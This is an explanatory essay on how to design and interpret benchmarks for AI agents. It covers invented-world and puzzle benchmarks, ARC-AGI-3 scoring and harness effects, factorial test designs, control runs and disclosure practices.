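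When GPT-5-mini had all the relevant pages, the invented names did not lower its score. Three other models scored 5 to 10 points higher with the invented names, perhaps because nothing they remembered interfered. The inferences are therefore no harder in the invented world, and the gaps in the other rows must come mostly from having to find the evidence or answer without it.

The model's lost knowledge does not explain all of that, because renaming also made the search tool worse. The search engine, which itself relies on a language model, found 56% of the relevant pages with real names and only 45% with invented ones.

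In the navigation task, testing only with real names can understate how much the page text helps. Adding the text raised GPT-5-mini's success rate by almost 11 points in the invented world but only 1.5 points in the real world. With real names, the model often knew where a link would lead. When it saw only links, in 48% of its steps it mentioned something that had not yet appeared on any page.

*AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also removes the meaning of the names. A rule-based program plays a game of guessing a hidden Pokémon, producing logs of 32,000 to 4 million tokens. In each round, the program searches for Pokémon with certain attributes and makes a guess, and the game reports which attributes of the guess are right. The tested model only reads a log and answers questions about it, so the benchmark measures how well a model can use an agent's history but not how well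 it acts.

The masked version replaces each Pokémon with a code such as "Item_84", and its attributes with codes too, but keeps the logical structure the same. The hardest questions require the model to find the one item that fits all the search results. With real Pokémon, GPT-4.1 got roughly 30% to 40% of these right in the shorter logs. Nearly every model fell to almost zero when codes were used instead.

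Fang and colleagues conclude that the models had relied on their knowledge of Pokémon instead of working out the overlap between lists. This is plausible because a model that remembers each creature's attributes can check a candidate without finding it in the log. But hundreds of similar codes may also be harder to tell apart than hundreds of names. The invented names in *SynthWorlds* sounded like real ones, and they didn't hurt performance when the model had all the pages. The two benchmarks differ too much for this comparison to settle the question, but a version of the game with invented creature names would show how much of the collapse comes from the codes.

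### Adjustable length and difficulty

*AgentCE-Bench* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles with two main parameters. The number of hidden slots sets how many decisions the agent has to make, and the decoy budget sets how many options are misleading.

One task is to complete a timetable with five days and seven periods a day. Thirty of the 35 courses are already in place, and the agent has to choose the other five. Each empty slot has 25 candidates and its own requirements. The whole timetable must also meet requirements, including a total of at least 85 credits and a total price of at most 10,895.

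In one slot, the course may cost at most 460 and have a difficulty of at most 4. The agent can filter the candidates by one attribute at a time, and these two limits rule out 17 of them, leaving the correct course, "Analysis 191", which costs 379, and seven decoys. Each decoy fits the slot but makes the finished timetable break an overall limit. While other slots are still empty, the running total can be within the limit, so the agent may not notice the mistake until several choices later. A tool reports only whether the timetable meets the overall limits, and the agent can use it a limited number of times.

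The generator builds each task so that any combination with even one decoy breaks an overall limit, which leaves a single solution. The tools only look things up in stored files. By contrast, Yang and colleagues estimate that the environment takes 34% of the running time on WebArena and 41% on τ²-bench, which includes a simulated customer.

The benchmark has 324 tasks in six domains: courses, meals, computer parts, shopping, travel and staff schedules. For each of the 13 models, the table shows the average score and the scores in the model's worst and best domains.

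| Model | Average | Worst domain | Best domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 397B-A17B | 84.9 | 77.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3.5 122B-A10B | 75.0 | 66.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 74.7 | 68.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 69.1 | 61.1 | 74.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 58.6 | 48.2 | 68.5 |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 57.1 | 53.7 | 64.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 46.9 | 40.7 | 51.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 46.0 | 42.6 | 51.9 |
| MiniMax M2 | 44.1 | 38.9 | 48.2 |
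| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.1 | 25.9 | 46.3 |
| MiroThinker mini | 10.2 | 3.7 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 3.4 | 1.9 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 |

Both parameters work as intended. In tests on three Qwen models, the number of steps rose with the number of slots when there were no decoys. With 15 slots, scores fell as the number of decoys rose. Yang and colleagues also made tool calls fail at random, and even a 10% failure rate lowered the scores of the one model they tested this way.

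All six domains use the same grid and the same kinds of tools with different labels. The similar scores across domains, which the paper takes as a sign of consistency, are therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on other kinds of planning. Each combination of slots and decoys also appears only once per domain, so a model's score for that combination rests on six tasks, which is too few to locate the exact point at which the model starts to fail.

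### When one parameter changes several things

Even when we know which parameter lowered a score, we can't always tell which skill failed. Adding hidden slots means more decisions, but also more tool calls, a longer history and more chances for a small mistake to ruin the task. The score can therefore fall even if no single decision is harder.

The decoy budget is a cleaner control because it doesn't change the number of slots or candidates. But each decoy that passes the filters gives the agent more prices and credits to look up and add, so some failures could be arithmetic errors by an agent that understood the problem. Giving the agent a tool that reports the running totals would show how many.

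The problem is clearer in *AgentLongBench*, where researchers can switch the format of the tool results. In the concise format, the search returns only the items that meet all the conditions. In the verbose format, it returns a separate list for each condition, and the model has to find the items that appear in every list. Verbose results are longer, so a log of a given length contains fewer rounds. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on logs of 128,000 tokens and Fang and colleagues' calculation of how much text a model must go through to answer a question.

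| Format | Question about | Text to go through (tokens) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbose | The game's feedback | 536 | 68.2% |
| Concise | The game's feedback | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Concise | The tool results | 3,041 | 36.0% |
| Verbose | The tool results | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy ranges from 25% to 68% even though the logs are equally long, so total length is a poor measure of difficulty. Fang and colleagues argue that the amount of relevant text explains the differences better, and the order of the four results fits this explanation. But the format also changes how many rounds the model has to follow and how crowded each result is. For the question about the one remaining item, it also changes the task. The model has to combine results from the whole log in the concise format, but only lists from a single round in the verbose format, so text density alone can't explain a gap in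 accuracy on that question.

### Games without instructions

The best-known artificial environments for agents are the games of ARC-AGI-3, which the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. An in-house studio designed them by hand, so they have no parameter for difficulty. Their main feature is that nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It has to find out what these actions do and what counts as winning. The grid changes only when the player acts. The first level is easy, and later ones combine what the player has learned with new elements. *VISTA* (2026) points out that an agent therefore has to carry its discoveries from level to level.

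According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, the games require only basic ideas about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that pursue goals. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that a million steps of random play didn't beat any level after the first. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation uses 55 private ones to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for its competition.

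The score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. For each completed level it is

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the median for people who completed the level at their first attempt. The maximum is 1.15, and an unfinished level scores zero. An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a cap stops very fast play on some levels from making up for unfinished ones.

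An agent that completes the first three of five levels, with twice as many actions as people, scores

(1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15 = 10%

although it has finished 60% of the levels. A low score can therefore hide a fair amount of progress.

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. A score of 100% corresponds to matching the pace of a typical successful player on every level, which is much better than an average person would do. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48%.

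### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The table shows later scores from ARC Prize's *Results*, next to scores on ARC-AGI-2, an older set of static puzzles in which the model infers a rule from a few examples.

| Date (2026) | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
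| 2 September | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| 17 October | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78.1% | 5.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 100.0% |

The games no longer separate the best models from one another, though they still separate them from smaller models. Scores on the static puzzles are poor predictors of the interactive scores. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 4 Carbon are less than two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but more than 90 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Part of that difference probably comes from the harness.

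At launch, the foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. Software that builds the prompt and drops old messages is still a harness, although *ARC-AGI-3* describes this as testing without one. The foundation wanted to exclude harnesses that people had designed for these games. One such harness, from Duke University, raised Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0.0% to 97.1% but left it at 0.0% on another game. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* separately lists scores from other set-ups, most of them self-reported results on public tasks.

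OpenAI objected in July to how the official harness limited its model's memory. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only its moves and short notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, or about 40 frames of 4,096 cells each. People need about 50 actions for the sixth level of one public game, so even a model that took no more actions than they do would have lost the start of the level before finishing it. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth of the output tokens.

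According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that it left out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair. It has since started reporting two kinds of score. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises long histories. Neither adds tools such as code execution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both scores for six reasoning settings.

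| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The reasoning setting makes a large difference in the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. Since the games are the same, much of the Standard score must reflect how well the model works from its own notes. That skill is useful, but its effect on the score undermines the claim in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the environments "isolate abstract reasoning".

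The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in the other direction, because the Provider Adapter contains no strategy for the games. It lets the model keep its own thoughts between moves, which the human players could also do. The 99.9% score is the better measure of whether Astra can discover unfamiliar rules, while the Standard score is more suitable for comparing developers' models through one common interface.

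### Perception or reasoning

A model could also fail because it can't make sense of the grid, which it receives as text. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that neither perception nor the input format limited performance, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one game with the Duke harness and the same interface. This evidence is weak because the Duke harness let the model run Python code on its history, which may have helped it read the grid. Success on one game also doesn't explain why the model scored zero on another.

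*DiG-bench* (2026) takes a more direct approach, imitating five of the public games with short strings of text instead of grids to find out how hard the puzzles are without the visual and spatial part. The text versions can't reproduce the games' logic exactly, because some of it is intrinsically spatial. If a model does better on them, the reason could be either the simpler input or a simpler puzzle.

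The question now matters less for the strongest models. The Provider Adapter changes what Astra remembers but not what a frame looks like, so a score of 99.9% indicates little trouble with perception. The low scores of earlier and smaller models are harder to interpret, since poor perception, memory or reasoning could each explain them.

The "efficiency" in the score counts only actions in the game, not the reasoning between them. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage in action efficiency for longer. Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempt plus a $5 bonus for each game they finished.

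### Learning the generator

New names and random seeds stop a model from reusing memorized answers, but anyone who can generate AgentCE-Bench puzzles can still train a model on thousands of them. The model could learn, for example, to calculate the overall totals before filling any slot. It would then do well on new puzzles of this kind, but its score wouldn't show whether it had become better at planning anything else.

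*ARC-AGI-3* suggests that something like this may have happened with the foundation's older puzzles, which represent each colour by a number. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colour for each number in its reasoning, although the prompt didn't say which number stood for which colour or mention ARC-AGI. This is strong evidence that the model had seen many such puzzles in training, but it doesn't show how much they helped. A developer could go further and have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the correct ones.

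For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation tried to make the private games unlike the public ones. It also monitors the gap between scores on the two sets, because a change could mean that the private games have leaked. The gap is hard to interpret because *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much harder, while ARC Prize's current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the private ones used for commercial models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the private ones.

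Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rapid rise came from training on similar games. Memory settings don't explain all of it, because Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness two months after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% without its earlier reasoning. Better general reasoning and training on similar games could both have produced that improvement.

### Whether the scores predict anything else

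Practice would matter less if scores in artificial worlds reliably predicted performance on real work, but there is little evidence either way. ARC Prize argues from the games' design that they make the same demands as real-world tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* offers some historical support. Ordinary language models did poorly on the first ARC puzzles for years, then scores rose when reasoning models arrived in late 2024. Progress on ARC-AGI-2 came at about the same time as useful coding agents. This history shows that the scores reflected an important change in models, but not that the higher-scoring of two models released in the same month will do better work.

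AgentCE-Bench offers even less evidence that its scores predict performance on real work. Yang and colleagues show that larger models score higher within three families, but a model's size doesn't show how well it does real work. Size doesn't reliably predict scores across families either, since Qwen3.5 27B beat the far larger GLM-4.7 by 28 points. A correlation with other agentic benchmarks would not be enough if it came from comparing small models with large ones, because Shi and colleagues found that a single factor explains most of the variation across 54 benchmarks. A more informative study would take models with similar overall scores and test whether those that resist decoys better also make fewer mistakes in real tasks such as scheduling.

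ARC Prize itself says a full score doesn't prove general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. GPT-6.2 reached 100% on 17 November 2026. Three days later, METR reported that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful. METR may have tested different models, but the tasks also differ in the feedback they give. A game moves to the next level once the player finds the right idea, whereas someone designing an evaluation has to judge whether the idea is any good.

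## Choosing what to measure and building a controlled test

A test that works well for choosing a product can be useless for studying how well a model plans. In *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub*, Rogge (2026) lists choosing the claim as the first step in designing an evaluation, and Bean and colleagues first recommend defining what the test should measure. Claims about agents usually concern a finished system, a model across many possible systems, or one skill.

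A buyer wants to know whether a system will do a particular job, such as handling refund requests correctly at an acceptable cost. The buyer should test the product as sold, with its own harness, on tasks like the ones it will face. The harness isn't a confound here, because the buyer needs a system that works, even if a good harness is making up for a mediocre model. Running each task several times will show how consistent the system is. Anthropic points out that teams without their own tests face weeks of testing whenever a better model comes out.

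A developer comparing models often needs a ranking that holds across harnesses, perhaps because the company hasn't built its harness yet or expects to replace it. According to Hardy and colleagues' reliability formula, adding a second or third harness can make such a ranking far more reliable than adding tasks can. A developer who has already chosen a harness only needs to test the models in that one.

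A researcher who claims that one model plans better than another needs a test that isolates planning. Scores collected to help buyers choose a model rarely support such a claim.

### The case for end-to-end scores

An end-to-end score grades the finished work. There are good reasons to prefer it to a set of isolated tests, even for some research.

Real work combines several skills. Someone fixing a bug has to find the relevant code, work out the cause, edit several files and run the tests, and the customer cares only whether the program works afterwards. A test that puts all the relevant code in the prompt removes what may be the hardest part of the job. A model can also be good at one skill and still fail at the whole task. On SafeActBench, GLM-5.2 judged proposed actions very well but rarely completed a chain of them.

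Scores on separate skills may also fail to predict how well a model does on a whole task. A model that plans well but searches badly may plan without the facts it needs. A model that is bad at arithmetic may still succeed by writing programs to do the calculations. Nobody has a reliable formula for turning a list of skill scores into a success rate on real tasks, but an end-to-end test measures that rate directly.

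Deciding what to look up is also part of reasoning. Whoever writes the static version of the flight problem has already made that decision by putting baggage fees in the prompt, so the static version tests a smaller part of reasoning rather than a purer form of it. Zhu and colleagues want strict controls, but they accept this point in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework*. They argue that agentic ability shows only over a series of decisions, changes to the environment and recoveries from failure.

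The results of Desai and colleagues on single-turn benchmarks suggest that isolated tests don't always isolate the abilities they are named for, either. A researcher who gives up realism to isolate an ability may gain little.

These arguments seem decisive for a buyer if the benchmark's tasks resemble the buyer's work. A code repair benchmark also mixes skills, but in different proportions than handling refunds requires.

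The argument about search is a reason for researchers to include search in the test while keeping the test controlled. A paired test can measure how much searching adds to the difficulty. An experiment can also test whether skills add up. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) proposes building each test case from one base task and several variants that each disturb a single ability, then publishing the resulting profile beside the end-to-end score. If a variant lowers the score, the ability it disturbs is supposed to be responsible. But changing one thing at a time can't reveal a difficulty that appears only when two demands coincide, so the test also needs variants that combine demands.

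A controlled test cannot show that its results carry over to real work. Showing that requires comparing the scores with how well the same systems do on actual jobs.

### One set of problems in eight versions

All the numbers in this example are invented. A designer writes 200 flight-booking problems set among made-up cities. In each, the agent has to book the cheapest flight that meets a travel policy. Every problem comes in eight versions, which combine three choices:

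- Information: the prompt contains the policy and all the flights, or the agent has to find them with tools.
- Plan: the prompt lists the steps (read the policy, open every page of results, rule out flights that break the policy, add the fees, compare, book), or it states only the goal.
- Length: the agent books just this flight, or it first books nine others for other travellers.

The scorer grades only the target flight, which comes last in the long versions, so a mistake in one of the nine earlier bookings doesn't itself count as a failure. The agent has to book through the same tool in all eight versions, so trouble with the call's format affects them all.

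Statisticians call this a factorial design. The table shows invented success rates for one model, in percent, and the gain from the plan, in percentage points.

| Length | Information | Plan given | No plan | Gain from the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Given | 96 | 93 | 3 |
| Short | Searched for | 85 | 78 | 7 |
| Long | Given | 89 | 80 | 9 |
| Long | Searched for | 74 | 41 | 33 |

The main effect of the plan is the average of the four versions with a plan minus the average of the four without:

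(96 + 85 + 89 + 74)/4 − (93 + 78 + 80 + 41)/4 = 86 − 73 = 13 points

Likewise, giving the agent the information instead of making it search raises the average score by 89.5 − 69.5 = 20 points, and using a short task instead of a long one raises it by 88 − 71 = 17 points. Going by these averages, search is the model's biggest problem.

The averages hide the most interesting result, though. The plan is worth between 3 and 33 points depending on the version. An interaction measures this kind of dependence. For plan and length, it is the average gain from the plan in long tasks minus the average gain in short ones:

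(9 + 33)/2 − (3 + 7)/2 = 21 − 5 = 16 points

Someone who changed only one thing at a time would have missed this. In this invented case, the easiest version scores 96%. Separately, removing the plan lowers that score by 3 points, adding search lowers it by 11, and adding length lowers it by 7. If these losses simply added up, the hardest version would score 75%, but it scores 41%. The defenders of end-to-end scores are right here that the effects of the skills don't simply add up, and testing the changes together puts the difference at 34 points.

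Different weaknesses would leave different patterns:

- If planning is the weakness, success drops without a plan even when the model has all the information.
- If search is the weakness, success is high whenever the prompt contains the information and low when the agent has to find it, even with a plan.
- If execution is the weakness, success is low even with both supplied, probably most of all in long tasks.

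The invented model doesn't exactly match any of these. On long tasks it scores fairly well when given either the plan (74%) or the information (80%), and badly when given neither. The plan lists what to look up, so the model's most likely weakness is deciding what to look up after a lot of other work. The trajectories could confirm this if, for instance, the agent opens every page of results for the early bookings but only one page for the last.

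Estimates of interactions are noisier than estimates of main effects. If the attempts are independent, the test's margin of error is about ±4 points for a main effect and ±7 points for the interaction. The test requires 1,600 attempts per model, or 4,800 with three harnesses.

Scores near 100% can also create a false interaction, because the plan can't add more than 7 points to a score of 93%. Comparing odds, meaning successes divided by failures, is one way to check for this. The plan multiplies the odds by about 1.8, 1.6, 2.0 and 4.1 in the four rows of the table. It still has the largest effect on the long tasks with search, but its effects in the other three rows no longer differ much.

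### What could still mislead

This design still leaves several confounds. Searching adds irrelevant flights to the context and requires extra tool calls, which can go wrong. The designer could give both versions the same irrelevant flights by putting everything a complete search would return into the static prompt. The nine extra bookings in the long versions add both text and work. Another version could add only the text by starting with nine completed bookings in its history.

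A plan can reveal facts as well as steps. The step "Add the fees" reveals that fees count, so the policy should include that fact in every version of the test. Plans can also conflict with other instructions, as Barres and colleagues suspected had happened on τ²-bench.

The harness is the hardest confound to rule out in this example. If it drops old tool results from the history, it does the most damage in long tasks with search, which is where the invented model fails. Repeating the design in a second harness would help show whether the harness causes those failures. The harness must also leave the decisions under test to the model, the condition that ComtradeBench violated. If the harness fetched every page of results automatically, the search versions would hardly test the model's ability to search.

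Some real benchmarks use matched versions. *EgoUseBench* (2026) gives agents a request to complete on a website and a first-person video that shows which object the request refers to. It has 200 computer-use tasks and 200 offline tasks for matched comparisons, which keep the websites and final goals the same. It also checks whether an agent could solve a task without the video, since a task that can be solved without it doesn't test whether the agent used it.

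### Control runs

Before testing any model, the designer should find out what the test does with agents whose ability is already known.

An agent that does nothing should fail all the flight problems. If the designer adds problems where no flight meets the policy, the agent will pass those, as happened with τ-bench's refusal tasks, unless the scorer also requires an explanation. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, similarly checks that a missing or invalid submission receives the lowest possible score and that the unchanged starting solution receives an expected baseline score.

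Running a scripted agent shows how many problems a shortcut can solve. For the flight problems, the script could book the lowest fare on the first page without reading the policy. If it passes 30% of them, a model's score of 41% is very weak evidence that the model used the policy.

*How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide Hugging Face published in November 2026, describes a task that involves measurements of graphene. According to a Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), the model had to fit curves to the peaks in the measurements and calculate a ratio that indicates defects. A script that only read off the heights of the peaks, without fitting curves, got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. A scorer that checked only the ratio would have given the script full marks, so the guide's developers added a check of the fitted values. The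 trajectories also showed why gpt-oss-120b failed 13 times: 11 of those attempts produced no result file, and only two contained a bad fit. The score alone would have made the model look much worse at fitting curves than the evidence shows.

A reference solution should pass every version, using the same tools and limits as the models. If it fails in one version, something is wrong with a tool, a limit or the scorer. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), which includes a 100-case benchmark, requires its scorers to accept the reference solution and reject invalid work. It also checks that a task is feasible by giving a capable model the solution, and that the task isn't too easy by giving a weaker model only the ordinary instructions. These checks can't prove that a scorer accepts every correct answer, because the reference solution is only one correct answer.

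### Which harness should be the standard

Researchers disagree about how to handle the harness when they compare models. Zhu and colleagues propose a single fixed harness for everyone. It would standardise how an agent's prompt is built, what it keeps in memory, and how it calls tools, while each benchmark would keep its own tasks and tools. They compare this to a wind tunnel, which makes differences between wings measurable even though it doesn't reproduce real flight. The standard would have numbered versions, and researchers would not directly compare scores from different versions.

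In their UniACE experiments, Zhu and colleagues moved seven benchmarks into one harness and compared the results with the published scores. The results show both the benefits and the risks of a shared harness. On a set of database tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 36.7% to 63.3%, mostly because structured tool calls replaced a text format that had caused parsing errors. On τ-bench's retail tasks, GPT-3.5 Turbo rose from 20.0% to 55.7% while GPT-4o fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, so the model that had scored lower now scored higher.

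Zhu and colleagues rightly present the reversal as evidence that rankings depend on the harness, but it is also a reason not to rely on their harness alone. They suspect that GPT-4o's longer outputs delayed its tool calls or broke the expected format. If so, the shared harness gave both models equal conditions but produced a score well below GPT-4o's ability. Their position paper defends controlled tests by comparing them to a written exam, where a candidate who fails is unlikely to succeed in practice. GPT-4o's result doesn't fit that comparison, because it did poorly in their harness but had solved more than twice as many of the same tasks in another.

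Another proposal is to test models in several harnesses and disclose the details. Kapoor and colleagues do this on HAL and publish all the logs. This shows which conclusions hold across harnesses, but it multiplies the cost and gives no single ranking when results differ between harnesses. *SkillBuffBench* (2026), which measures what reusable instructions called Skills add to an agent, limits one source of variation by having each task, rather than the harness, specify the permitted tools and their versions. That makes harnesses easier to compare, though it may remove some of what makes a commercial harness good.

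The remaining option is to run each model in its best harness. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) reports that proprietary models did best in their developers' own software, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in Anthropic's agent kit. This option keeps a poorly suited harness from lowering a model's score and comes closest to what buyers get, but the score then partly reflects the developer's engineering. Picking the highest of several scores also inflates the result by chance. If a model were equally good in three harnesses and chance gave each score a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of the three would overstate its ability by about 1.7 points on average. Choosing the harness on separate practice tasks avoids this.

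Testing with several harnesses seems best for ranking models in general, since the other two proposals can't show whether the ranking would hold with other harnesses. A fixed harness is more useful in a factorial experiment, which mainly compares the same model's results on different versions of a task. A buyer should use the harness that comes with the product.

### What benchmark papers disclose

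All these proposals require developers to disclose what they ran. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older static ones, such as the mathematics set GSM8K. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in up to five fields. The harness field didn't apply to the static benchmarks.

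| Field | Agent benchmarks | Static benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and scorer | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | – |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest among the agent benchmarks, at 0.70, partly because it counted failures by type. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20. None of the eight identified its environment by a digest, a fingerprint that changes whenever a container's contents change. Several gave only a name or tag, which can later point to different contents.

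Leaving out the harness field slightly lowers the average for agent benchmarks, to 0.36, which contradicts Moghadasi and Ghaderi's claim that the field lowers that average. The cost field was scored inconsistently. MBPP, a static benchmark, got full marks for reporting the cost of training, while SWE-bench got zero although it also reported some training compute. Leaving out cost narrows the gap between static and agent benchmarks only from 0.28 to 0.24, so this inconsistency doesn't explain most of the gap.

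The audit is a pilot in which one person scored each paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor could reasonably change a few scores. It covers the papers that introduced the benchmarks, not developers' later reports of new results. Those reports may be no better. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) discusses a week in which published results made Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 look better at agentic coding than GPT-6. He complains that developers publish such results with very little information about the harness, prompts, tools or sampling.

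Disclosure takes little effort, but it doesn't guarantee a sound test, since a developer can fully describe a bad experiment. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the harness write a record of its version, settings, costs and failures after every run, and they supply small patches that do this for two existing harnesses.

### Where the guides disagree

The guides from late 2026 agree on many basics, such as testing the scorer before trusting it. Their advice conflicts on other points, sometimes within the same guide.

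In the Hugging Face guide, Ghosh, Burtenshaw and Solaiman (2026) argue that keeping methods, code and data private makes an evaluation harder for others to examine or build on. However, published tasks can end up in training data. The Korean summary reports that 60% of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index now rests on private tests or withheld answers. It also cites a study in which 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a score from only one source. As a compromise, the guide proposes protecting the test items where necessary but publishing the harness, the scoring method and the reasons for the task design. Outsiders could then find flaws in the scoring, but they couldn't find ambiguous tasks like those in τ-bench without seeing the test items.

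Choosing hard tasks can also make a controlled comparison more difficult. Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, recommends tasks at the edge of what the best models can do. *OWE-Bench* follows a similar policy. About 400 proposed tasks passed its automated checks, and reviewers accepted only the best 26, after excluding tasks that leading agents already did well. The paper warns that the low scores are partly a result of this selection, which can also bias comparisons against the models used for it. If designers discard everything that model A can solve, A starts at a disadvantage to model B. A factorial test also needs some easier problems, because a model that fails all eight versions of a problem gives no basis for comparing them.

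Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, doubts that harder tasks are the right remedy when the best models tie. On ALE-Bench, a programming contest, the ten best systems differ in contest score but tie when scored only on whether they beat the median human. Hu recommends graded credit, with cost reported separately. Graded credit works for tasks with a natural scale, such as making a program faster, but is less suitable for tasks such as issuing refunds, where a nearly correct result is useless.

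It is harder to make a task both valuable and diagnostic. Steunebrink wants tasks with real business value and results that show more than an average. In one OWE-Bench task, the agent has to improve an aircraft design using a parts catalogue and the autopilot's code, without access to the simulator that grades the result. Only one of 112 attempts, by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the maximum score. The task resembles real engineering, but a bad design could come from poor physics, a poor choice of parts or too little checking. A detailed rubric could show which requirement the design missed, but not which of these weaknesses caused the failure.

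To tell weak planning from weak physics, the benchmark's designer could give the model the right parts or a plan and see whether its aircraft design improves, as in the flight-booking example. This is practical for bookings because a program can generate hundreds of matched problems. An aircraft task takes an expert a lot of work to build, and deciding how to approach it is a large part of an engineer's job. A benchmark with 26 such tasks can support a claim about that kind of engineering work, but it would need many more attempts, and probably simpler tasks, to separate the two weaknesses.
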